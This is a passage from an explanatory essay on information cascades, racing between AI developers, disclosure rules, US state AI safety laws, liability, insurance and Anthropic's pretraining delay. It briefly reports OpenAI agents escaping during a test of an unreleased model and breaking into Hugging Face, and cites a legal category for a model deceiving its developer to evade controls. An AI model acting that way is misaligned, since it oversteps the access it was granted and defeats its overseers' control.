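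Some people involved don't accept that competition excuses the companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. State lawmakers also put the responsibility on the companies. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published that month, the sponsors of three state AI laws asked the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing themselves.

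### Where developers may still copy one another

A race explains why developers hurry, but not why they choose the same products. Google and Microsoft both announced general chatbots within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, partly because they were competing for the same customers and partly because ChatGPT had just shown that this kind of product worked. Nobody had comparable evidence about the alternatives.

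Developers also copy one another's safety policies. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and fear that some will now use its change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Copying can raise standards too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Other companies, he writes, then became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that this company's lead also speeds up the whole field.

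Beliefs about rivals matter most when no developer wants to be the only one to hurry. Suppose that customers and regulators punish a developer that skips tests alone, costing it $2.5 billion, but blame nobody in particular if both skip them. The shared blame protects each developer much as copying Anna protects Ben. If B tests, A now earns $4.5 billion by hurrying and $5 billion by testing, so it tests. If B hurries, A still earns more by hurrying. A will hurry if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will. A false rumour about B's release date could therefore start a rush that neither company wanted, and reliable news that B was still testing could prevent it.

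Governments can make the same mistake about foreign rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". An OpenAI researcher who signed the petition compared the competition to the Manhattan Project. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued.

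Mowshowitz thinks that the laboratories spend too little on safety even for their own commercial good, and that spending more would bring them more users and sales. If he is right, the race may not fully explain the low spending, because a developer could spend more without waiting for its rivals. The low spending would be a shared mistake, and imitation would be one possible cause, since a company that bases its safety budget on its rivals' budgets would repeat their error.

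### Reasons to doubt the race story

The people calling for a slowdown may gain from one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks was winning the competition. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share listing days before its June call for a pause. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

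A leader gains more than a laggard from freezing everyone's position, so the suspicion is reasonable. It explains less well why OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, also endorsed the petition, unless both expect the rules to burden smaller rivals more. Developers who claim that nobody can slow down alone also give themselves an excuse not to slow down. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of publicly supporting safety while paying lobbyists to oppose it, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A developer trapped in a race should welcome rules that bind all its rivals, so such lobbying is evidence against its claim to be trapped. The training pauses are evidence on the other side, because the companies gave something up by pausing.

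Moving fast may also be the right decision. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train better models quickly is defence. AI is becoming very good at breaking into computer systems, and he sees a short period in which defenders can use the best models to secure critical systems. He also says that advances in safety have often depended on advances in capability. For example, researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

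These are better arguments for building powerful models than for releasing them to everyone. Defenders can use a model under a restricted release such as Project Glasswing. Wide use does reveal faults that no laboratory thought to test for, and customers benefit sooner. But OpenAI learned what its agents would do to Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, so finding that danger did not require a release.

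## Designs that change what firms know about each other's results

Other AI developers could learn from the escape of OpenAI's agents because OpenAI disclosed it. Ordinary companies usually announce that they have adopted AI but reveal little about how it went. A government or trade body can help firms learn from one another by publishing adopters' results, which give later firms new evidence. Publishing a list of adopters can instead set off copying.

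### Adoptions and outcomes

Suppose a trade body lists the insurers that have bought an AI claims system. In the cascade model, if each insurer's trial is right 70% of the time, the first two purchases put the odds that the system works at about 3 to 1, and later purchases don't change those odds. If the body also published the trial results, readers might learn that the second insurer's trial had gone badly and that it had decided to buy by tossing a coin. The odds would then be even, and the third insurer would rely on its own trial. A list without results could still raise spending. European firms planned to invest more in AI after hearing how many competitors had invested, although they weren't told how those investments had turned out.

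Publishing outcomes can't inform firms about options that nobody has tried. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model with two options, one paying 1 or −1 and the other 2 or −2. Everyone sees an option's payoff once someone has tried it, yet people can settle permanently on the first option without anyone testing the second.

For example, suppose system A has already saved every insurer that uses it $1 million. System B will either save $2 million or lose $2 million, with even odds. An insurer whose trial of B went well puts B's chance of success at 70%, so it expects B to save it $0.8 million (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2) and chooses A. Every insurer chooses A whatever its trial of B shows, and nobody finds out whether B would have saved twice as much.

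A subsidised trial can fill this gap cheaply. A grant of just over $200,000 would persuade an insurer with a good trial to use B. B has a 70% chance of working, and if it does, each later insurer would gain an extra $1 million by switching, so the expected gain across ten later insurers is $7 million. An insurer whose trial of B went badly would need more than $1.8 million to accept, so a small grant attracts only insurers whose trials went well. The scheme works only if the insurer publishes its result and the result is clear. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if payoffs are noisy, people can settle on the worse option even after trying both several times.

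### Early users who act on their own evidence

The economist Daniel Sgroi proposed making the first few people in line "guinea pigs" who must follow their own private information. Later people can then treat each early choice as a separate piece of evidence. In the cascade model, the first firm does this anyway because it has nobody to copy. With trials that are 70% accurate, adding more such firms has a large effect:

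| Firms at the front that follow their own trials | Later firms that choose correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 (the basic model) | 75% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 98% |

Suppose ten firms in an industry of a hundred had to decide without copying others. Those ten would make about 3 mistakes in total, compared with 2.6 if they could copy. The other ninety would make about 7 mistakes instead of 22.

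The independent firms don't all have to come first, and nobody needs to know which firms they are. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) studies a line of people in which each has some chance of ignoring everyone else. A wrong cascade can last forever if these independent people become rare too quickly, but if they stay common, they keep making avoidable mistakes. The best compromise is to make each person's chance of acting independently inversely proportional to their place in line.

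With trials that are 70% accurate, their formula would make roughly the first 23 firms independent, then about 24% of firms around the hundredth place in line and 2.4% around the thousandth. By the thousandth place, a firm would choose wrongly less than 1% of the time. Doubling the size of the industry would add only about 17 independent firms. These figures are rough for a real industry because the formula is exact only for very long lines.

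Some people are naturally independent. Players in cascade experiments often trust their own signal more than they should, which Peres and colleagues cite as a reason for their study. But they point out that in an earlier model by Bernardo and Welch, mild stubbornness was not enough, and wrong cascades still occurred unless some people ignored the crowd entirely.

### Sealed decisions

Keeping early decisions secret makes firms decide independently without ordering them to ignore the crowd. For example, ten hospitals could each submit a decision on an AI system by the same date, and a health agency could then publish all ten at once. None of the ten could copy another, so the table's 93% figure would apply to the hospitals that decide later. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) gives a small example in which nearly all private evidence is right two thirds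 of the time. Hiding the first person's choice from the second cuts the chance of a wrong herd from about 33% to about 26%.

It is hard to get hospitals to take part. The first ten are each right 70% of the time and the eleventh is right 93% of the time, so each would rather be the eleventh. Secrecy also doesn't make the decisions independent if all ten hospitals asked the same consultant.

A payment could make up for the disadvantage of going early, but it can also make early adoption weaker evidence that the technology works. *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption* (Lukyanov and Zolotarev, 2026) models a government that pays some early users to adopt a technology while later users watch. Suppose an AI system costs $60,000 and saves $100,000 if it works. Before any trial, the chance that it works is 50%. A good trial raises that chance to 70%, so the expected saving is $70,000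 and an early firm buys. A bad trial lowers it to 30%, so the firm would buy only with a rebate of at least $30,000.

A later firm has no trial of its own and sees only that the early firm bought the system. If no early firm gets a rebate, the purchase implies a 70% chance that the system works, and the later firm buys too. If every early firm gets one, the later firm learns nothing from the purchase. If the government secretly gives rebates to a third of early firms, the chance is 60%, the lowest at which copying is worthwhile. If more than a third get secret rebates, later firms stop copying.

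Lukyanov and Zolotarev find that partial disclosure can do better than either secrecy or full openness. Suppose the government wants to give rebates to half of the early firms. If it names half of the subsidised firms and keeps the rest secret, a purchase by an unnamed firm implies a 60% chance of success, and later firms copy it. This helps only when the government wants people to copy, for example because each household that installs solar panels cuts pollution for everyone. In this example, if each purchase were worth less than $10,000 to outsiders, the government would do best to name every subsidised firm. The case for keeping subsidies secret is therefore weak for AI systems that might harm outsiders.

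Paying firms to run a trial and publish the result avoids the problem, because later firms can see the result and don't need to guess why an earlier firm adopted.

### Who speaks first in the boardroom

A board can use some of the same ideas when it votes on an AI project. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still follow the Sanhedrin's practice of letting junior judges vote first. They offer no evidence from company boards.

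Suppose a board has seven directors. The chair's judgement is right 80% of the time and the other six are right 70% of the time, each on separate evidence. They vote aloud, each for the option that seems best given their own evidence and the votes so far, and toss a coin when the evidence balances. If the chair votes first, the others follow, so the board is right 80% of the time.

The result is worse if the chair votes last. The first two junior directors to agree start a cascade among the rest, and the majority is right only 75% of the time. The chair's vote matters only if the other six split three to three. If all seven write down their votes before anyone speaks, the majority is right 89% of the time.

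When directors vote in reverse order of seniority, the chair's vote can't sway junior directors, but they can still follow one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, in general, cascades still form quickly in this order unless each later voter is better informed than all the earlier ones combined.

Written votes help less if all seven directors have read only the same management paper. A signed vote also exposes a director who disagrees to the career risks that Anna and Ben faced, so an anonymous first ballot may reveal more.

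### When an independent test helps

An independent laboratory that tests an AI system and publishes the result gives every firm the same new evidence. Whether this improves decisions depends on how accurate the test is and when the laboratory publishes it. These figures again assume that each firm's own trial is 70% accurate:

| Public test | Later firms that choose correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
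| 65% accurate, published before anyone decides | 79% |
| 72% accurate, published before anyone decides | 72% |
| 90% accurate, published before anyone decides | 90% |
| 72% accurate, published after a cascade has begun | 84% |

The test that is 72% accurate does harm when it comes first because every firm, including Firm 1, follows it and ignores its own trial. A slightly better-informed leader does harm for the same reason. If a test that comes first is more accurate than a firm's own trial, it must be more than about 75% accurate to improve decisions, and the same is true of a better-informed leader.

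The weaker test helps because Firm 1 still relies on its own trial, so Firm 2 can learn from what Firm 1 does. The 72% test helps when it comes late, because by then the early purchases have revealed some private evidence, and an unfavourable result makes firms look at their own trials again.

A general score for an AI model probably resembles the weaker test, because an insurer would learn less about flood claims from it than from a trial on its own files. Publishing the score is therefore safe in this theoretical model. A respected certificate is riskier if firms treat it as a substitute for their own trials.

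If a test found a danger, a laboratory would struggle to justify withholding the result until firms had committed themselves. It could get much of the same benefit by asking firms to submit their trial results before it publishes its own, then releasing all the results together.

### How much any disclosure policy can achieve

Brandl and colleagues examined a much more powerful planner. The planner sees every past choice but nobody's private evidence, decides what to tell each new person about the past, and can offer to pay for one of the two choices. They count learning as efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite even when the line of people never ends.

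A mathematical proof shows that, for a broad class of private evidence, if learning is inefficient without intervention, no disclosure policy can make it efficient, even when combined with payments from a finite budget. In this class, firms occasionally get very strong evidence, but not often enough to make learning efficient. In a typical case, one firm in a hundred has a trial that leaves at most a 1% chance that the system works, and one in a thousand has a trial that leaves at most a 0.1% chance.

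If the planner gives a firm precise information about the past, the firm is likely to choose well but will nearly always ignore its own trial, so the next firm learns little from its choice. Vaguer information lets the next firm learn more but makes the first firm choose wrongly more often.

Paying firms to go against the crowd encourages them to use their own evidence, but each refusal makes the crowd look more certain, so the next offer has to be larger. For learning to stay efficient, the planner must keep making offers that approach the full value of a correct choice. Brandl and colleagues also showed that the planner would seldom have to pay, because few people accept. Actual spending can be as small as the planner likes if its capacity to make offers is unlimited.

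The result leaves room for useful policy in real industries. It concerns an endless line of firms, and a policy can prevent many mistakes without making learning efficient in this sense, as the example with the hidden first choice shows. It also assumes that the planner cannot see private evidence. If everyone's evidence were public, learning would be efficient even with weak trials, which is a strong argument for collecting results instead of refining what firms hear about one another's decisions.

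Yet publishing results quickly can cause a different problem when firms have different needs. *Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li, 2025) considers two products of unknown quality and buyers who differ in which one suits them. Only people who choose a product produce information about it. If early news about one product is very good, everyone may buy it, and the other may never be tested properly, even if it is just as good and would suit some buyers better.

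Their remedy is for the designer to publish nothing for a fixed period, while buyers follow their own tastes and try both products, and then to publish everything. This almost always leads to the efficient outcome in the long run if both products attract some buyers at the start. Koh and Li also found that rare reports of failure let confidence in both good products grow together, while conspicuous breakthroughs produce the greatest imbalance. Press releases about AI successes are closer to breakthroughs.

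However, their measure counts only buyers' final choices. A hospital that bought a faulty product during the silent period would suffer harm that the agency could have prevented. Silence is more defensible when the question is fit, such as which of two drafting tools lawyers prefer, than when it is safety.

People who report results may also shade them with good intentions. In the model in *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2025), buyers write reviews to help future buyers. A mildly disappointed reviewer may want the next person to try the product anyway, since another trial would inform everyone after them. Under the best reviewing rule, reviewers therefore describe very good and very bad experiences accurately and middling ones vaguely. Smirnov and Starkov conclude that some vagueness makes consumers better off overall. A company deciding whether to rely on an AI system might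 prefer the exact error rate, and a standard form that asks for figures would leave the writer less room to be vague.

### The new state laws

Three American states have passed laws that require some AI developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply only to developers of frontier models, the largest ones, and are strictest for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

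Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These documents add to shared knowledge because rival developers can read them. But developers may wait until the day of release to publish them and may remove trade secrets.

Incident reports reach far fewer people. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will instead produce annual reports that combine incidents and remove names, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028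 in New York. Officials may share individual reports with other government bodies, but neither law requires them to warn other developers.

A yearly total of incidents is much less useful to a rival than an account of what went wrong, because a developer that reads "four incidents" cannot check whether its own model has the same faults. Keeping the details confidential may still be better if developers would otherwise report less, and a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers.

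The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from the theft or misuse of model weights. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents in July 2026 might not have met any of these conditions.

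Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any departures and recommends improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and that the fee cannot depend on the findings.

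California's legislators had considered something similar in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That date would have given the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Neither California nor New York now requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

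Unlike the independent tests in the cascade model, an Illinois audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, not whether the model is safe. A developer with a lax framework could pass easily. But published audits could help rivals trust each other. They could supply part of the evidence that Anthropic wants before it commits to matching its competitors' safeguards, although an annual report might be many months old when a rival has to decide.

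Illinois also does the most to inform a developer's own board, but not the boards of other firms. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers must let employees report concerns anonymously and must send officers and directors a summary every quarter. A director could learn from this that several engineers think testing was too short, which a management paper might omit.

### What aviation did with near misses

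Airlines once had the same problem sharing warnings. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's.

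In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

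This system differs from the state AI laws in what it collects and publishes. Pilots report near misses, which are much more common than crashes, and other pilots can read what happened. California and New York will collect mainly reports of severe incidents and combine them into totals. Developers must file reports themselves, although members of the public may also submit them.

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reporting. Aircraft and training improved too, and after the TWA crash the FAA also required airliners to carry alarms that warn of approaching ground. The management researchers Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found more direct evidence in a study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in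 which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. This suggests that firms can learn from one another's failures, but that a database alone will not make them notice the less dramatic ones.

### What ordinary adopters still lack

None of the three state laws requires a hospital, bank or insurer to report how well its AI works. A hospital's directors can read a developer's assessment of whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, but they can't learn from it whether the model writes accurate discharge letters. To judge that, they depend on their own trials, the seller's claims and whatever other adopters choose to reveal.

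A voluntary register of AI trials would help only if it included the failures. In the earlier example, a bad system did well in forty firms' trials and badly in sixty. If every firm with a good result reported it but only half of those with bad results did, a reader who assumed the register was complete would put the odds that the system works at about 58 to 1.

Firms could avoid this error by registering each trial before it starts, as medical researchers do. A reader would then see that thirty of the hundred trials had no reported result and could ask why. Each entry would need to state what the firm planned to measure, whether anyone paid for the trial and whether the firm kept the system afterwards.

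Competing firms have less reason to share such results than airlines have to share information about hazards. A crash makes passengers nervous about every airline, while a failed chatbot costs one insurer money, and reporting the failure would help its rivals avoid the same mistake. Sharing should therefore be easiest among organisations that do similar work without competing, such as hospitals in different regions. In more competitive industries, a trade body could open its register only to firms that submit their own results.

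## Designs that change rewards and timing

To change what people like Ben and developers A and B do, a company or government has to change what they gain by hurrying, or let them commit in smaller steps. Better information would not have changed Ben's decision, because he knew that his own trial had gone badly and bought the claims system to protect his career. It would not have slowed developers A and B either, because they already agreed about the danger.

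### Pay and evaluation

Ben copied Anna because the people judging him could see his purchase but not his trial. Suppose his insurer's auditors run the trial and send the result straight to the board. The directors then know the trial went badly whatever he buys, and his reputation averages 33% either way. Copying no longer protects him, so he may as well do what is best for the insurer. But an executive who knows the board will see every result may avoid ambitious trials, or run none.

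Owning shares restrains executives mainly on large commitments, while pay that depends on beating competitors can encourage them to copy one another. Suppose all of an executive's rivals have bought an AI system that has an even chance of earning $8 million or losing $10 million. If he buys it too, he matches them either way. If he stays out, he ends up either $8 million behind or $10 million ahead. Staying out is better on average, but an executive who would lose his job for falling $8 million behind will buy. Comparing executives with rivals stops them from collecting bonuses for an industry-wide boom, so a board could keep the comparison for ordinary results and judge large AI projects against the company's own forecasts.

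Deferring part of an executive's pay would weaken the reward for following fashion. In Wang's study of information technology, that reward came before any gains in performance. The study, like the research on fund managers' dismissals, is evidence that pressure to herd exists, but it does not test whether a different contract would change a decision about AI.

### Liability

In the test-or-deploy example, a company skipped a worthwhile test because it bore less than 47.5% of the harm from a faulty product. Liability law can raise the share of harm the company bears by letting injured people sue, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. The harm in that example equals 200 months of the product's benefit, so a company worth less than 95 months of benefit would skip the test under any liability rule.

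Much of American accident law also depends on fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a new AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. If courts judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, a company that skips a test along with all its rivals may escape liability, protected by shared blame as Ben was.

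Courts can reject the defence that a company followed industry practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. The industry had adopted the technology too slowly, so liability can also punish excessive caution.

Liability can slow a race if the damages are large enough. Developer A gains $3 billion in sales by hurrying, but runs a 10% chance of an accident that costs it $10 billion. It would test first only if it also expected to pay more than $20 billion in damages after an accident. A start-up could not pay that much, so the threat of damages would restrain it less than it would restrain a large company.

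Useful adoption is delayed because a company can't charge for all of a product's benefits. If users keep half the benefit and the company bears all the harm, the company will run the three-month test whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 1.2%, although the test is worthwhile for society only above 2.4%. Products with a chance of a fault between those figures would reach users three months later than is best for society.

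Amodei thinks liability alone is not enough and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz agrees, calling liability a vital tool but saying its incentives do not align well enough for it to be sufficient.

### Insurance

Insurance can reinforce or undo the effect of liability, depending on whether the insurer can check that the company tested. For the same product, with a 5% chance of being unsafe, an insurer that covers all the harm expects to pay out 10 months of benefit if the company skips the test and 4 months if it tests. If the insurer can check, it can charge less to a company that tests. The company then saves 6 months of benefit in premiums and loses 2.85 months through delay, so it tests. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same premium either way, and the company deploys at once without testing. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

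Insurers also receive claims from many customers, including some for failures the customers never announce. If an insurer quotes a hospital $90,000 a year to cover a drafting tool that saves $80,000, the hospital may learn more from the quote than from a list of forty adopters. But when a technology is new, insurers have few claims to learn from and may base their prices on one another's.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated an economy of 300 firms whose decisions came from a small language model, Qwen3-8B. Over 300 simulated days, the firms chose whether to buy AI from four vendors. In one version, they could also insure against losses from AI failures. By the end, 84.4% of firms used AI when insurance was available and 75.0% when it was not. The gap was much wider earlier, and averaged 26 to 30 percentage points over the whole period. An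 average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance, compared with 4.3 without it.

Insurance therefore sped up adoption in the simulation, which is useful if firms are too cautious. It may also have raised total losses. Firms bore $4.64 million in insurable losses without insurance and $3.08 million with it, while insurers paid $4.70 million. If these figures cover the same kinds of loss, the total rose by about two thirds, because more firms used AI for longer.

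This is weak evidence about real firms, mainly because Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so insured firms never became careless. They also held constant adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover. These are two of the main ways insurance could make a rush worse. The researchers also wrote the profiles that made some firms more sensitive to risk or to their peers, and they ran each version only three times. The difference in bankruptcies was 13 firms against 4 across all the runs. Experiments with other AI agents have given conflicting results on whether such agents herd more or less than people, so it is hard to know whether real managers would react as these agents did.

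### Control rights

Some companies limit their shareholders' influence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty helps directors defend a costly delay in deployment but doesn't require one. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not people injured by the company's products. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough to bring a case.

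Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company described the trust in 2023, its trustees held no shares and could elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could still change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Such arrangements reduce share-price pressure, but they can protect leaders who want to move quickly as well as those who want to be cautious. Mark Zuckerberg used his control of Meta's shareholder votes to spend more on AI when investors disapproved. Formal power can also fail when staff and investors resist it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

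Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 exposed its arrangements to public shareholders for the first time. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. They had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before.

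Investors evidently did not punish the delay that morning, but they may have thought it would cost little, or hoped for rules that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. A harder test would be an expensive delay that the trust's directors wanted and most shareholders opposed.

### Pilots before large commitments

A firm that starts with a small pilot loses less if it has followed its rivals into a mistake. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* shows how this choice depends on how fast AI improves and how easily a firm can upgrade its system. In the paper's model, a firm's yearly earnings from AI equal its skill at using the technology multiplied by the quality of the available AI models. The following example puts the paper's illustrative numbers in millions of dollars.

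Installing a system costs $2 million and would earn $0.8 million in the first year. Next year's models will be 80% better on average, but the exact improvement is uncertain. Because the installed system is rigid, it captures only a fifth of that improvement, though using it increases the firm's skill by a quarter. The second year's earnings are then worth about $1.10 million today, so installing now loses $98,000.

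A pilot costs $120,000 and raises the firm's skill by half. The next year, the firm installs a system only if the new models are good enough to repay the cost. The pilot is worth $117,000 on average, counting the cases in which the firm decides not to install. Waiting without a pilot is worth only $14,000, because a less skilled firm needs much better models to profit.

If the system captured four fifths of the improvement, installing now would be worth $358,000, more than the pilot. Firms should therefore care whether they can replace the model inside a system without rebuilding everything around it.

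Faster AI progress can be a reason to postpone full deployment, even though an executive might cite it as a reason to commit now. If the firm expected next year's models to be 140% better instead of 80% better, the pilot would be worth $726,000, while installing the rigid system now would be worth $16,000.

The model also supports setting conditions in advance for expanding or abandoning a pilot. A written rule would make it harder for a board to expand a failing pilot just because a rival had made an announcement. The model's numbers are not estimates from real firms, and it covers only two periods. Its author, Gaurav Tewari, works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

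### Staged release

Developers can limit early harm by releasing a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In the test-or-deploy example, the developer could give its product to 2% of users for three months. If this finds 80% of faults, compared with 60% in a laboratory test, and harm is proportional to the number of users, the expected loss from harm and delay is about 5 months of benefit. The expected loss is about 7 months with the laboratory test and 10 with immediate release.

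Staged release helps less if one user could do most of the damage, for example by using the model to design a weapon. Choosing trusted users reduces that risk, but their use may be less likely to reveal how a criminal would misuse the model. Everyone outside the group must also wait while the chosen organisations gain an advantage.

A staged release does little to reduce racing between developers unless rivals also stage their releases. A developer that opens its model to 2% of users while its competitor opens to everyone may lose customers permanently.

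### When harms appear slowly, and when delay has victims

Acemoglu and Lensman argue for gradual adoption because a danger can become visible before every sector depends on the technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After one year without a disaster, the estimated chance that it is dangerous falls to 5.3%, and after three years it falls to 1.4%. A few sectors can begin early, especially those that could switch back, and others can follow as the estimate falls. In their model, a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough, because potential damage differs between sectors. A regulator would need separate rules for, say, hospitals and advertising agencies, and may not know enough to set them.

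This argument is weaker if faults appear through use and not just with time. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses. Ten hospitals that each use a system 1,000 times a year would wait ten years on average to see one case, while a thousand hospitals would wait about five weeks. Slow adoption would then delay discovery of the fault, although it would also limit the damage in the meantime.

The pilot model gives some support to learning through use. In the example above, the firm learned half as much from installing the rigid system as from a pilot. If it learned as much from installing as from the pilot, installing at once would be worth $122,000, slightly more than the pilot's $117,000.

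Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would save four people a month if it works. If there is a 5% chance that the tool is unsafe, delaying it for a three-month test would lead to 11.4 deaths on average. If the test finds 60% of faults, it saves lives overall only if a faulty tool would kill more than 380 people before anyone withdrew it. People who die because of the delay are also harder to identify than the victims of a faulty tool, so officials may give them too little weight.

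A trial that randomly assigns some hospitals to use the tool can reduce this conflict, since patients in those hospitals benefit while the others provide a comparison. Rapid adoption without that comparison would provide less evidence, because nobody would know how many patients would have died without the tool.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, explained that the company had decided these models needed better alignment and security than it then had. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in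 new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's pretraining delay might be an ordinary gap between training runs. An ordinary gap would not explain why Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety-related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

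The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. The wait applies to internal use, which can begin long before release. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

Outside forecasters expect the training delay to have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later, Anthropic has probably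 lost little of its technical lead, even if its customers wait longer for a product.

The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI automates AI research. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. It estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

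In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation.

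In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland is more favourable and sees value in practising the method, but his group wants a pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right that making such AI safe would take many years, the differences between two days, two weeks and two months matter less than whether governments can agree on a longer slowdown.

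### Agreements and antitrust law

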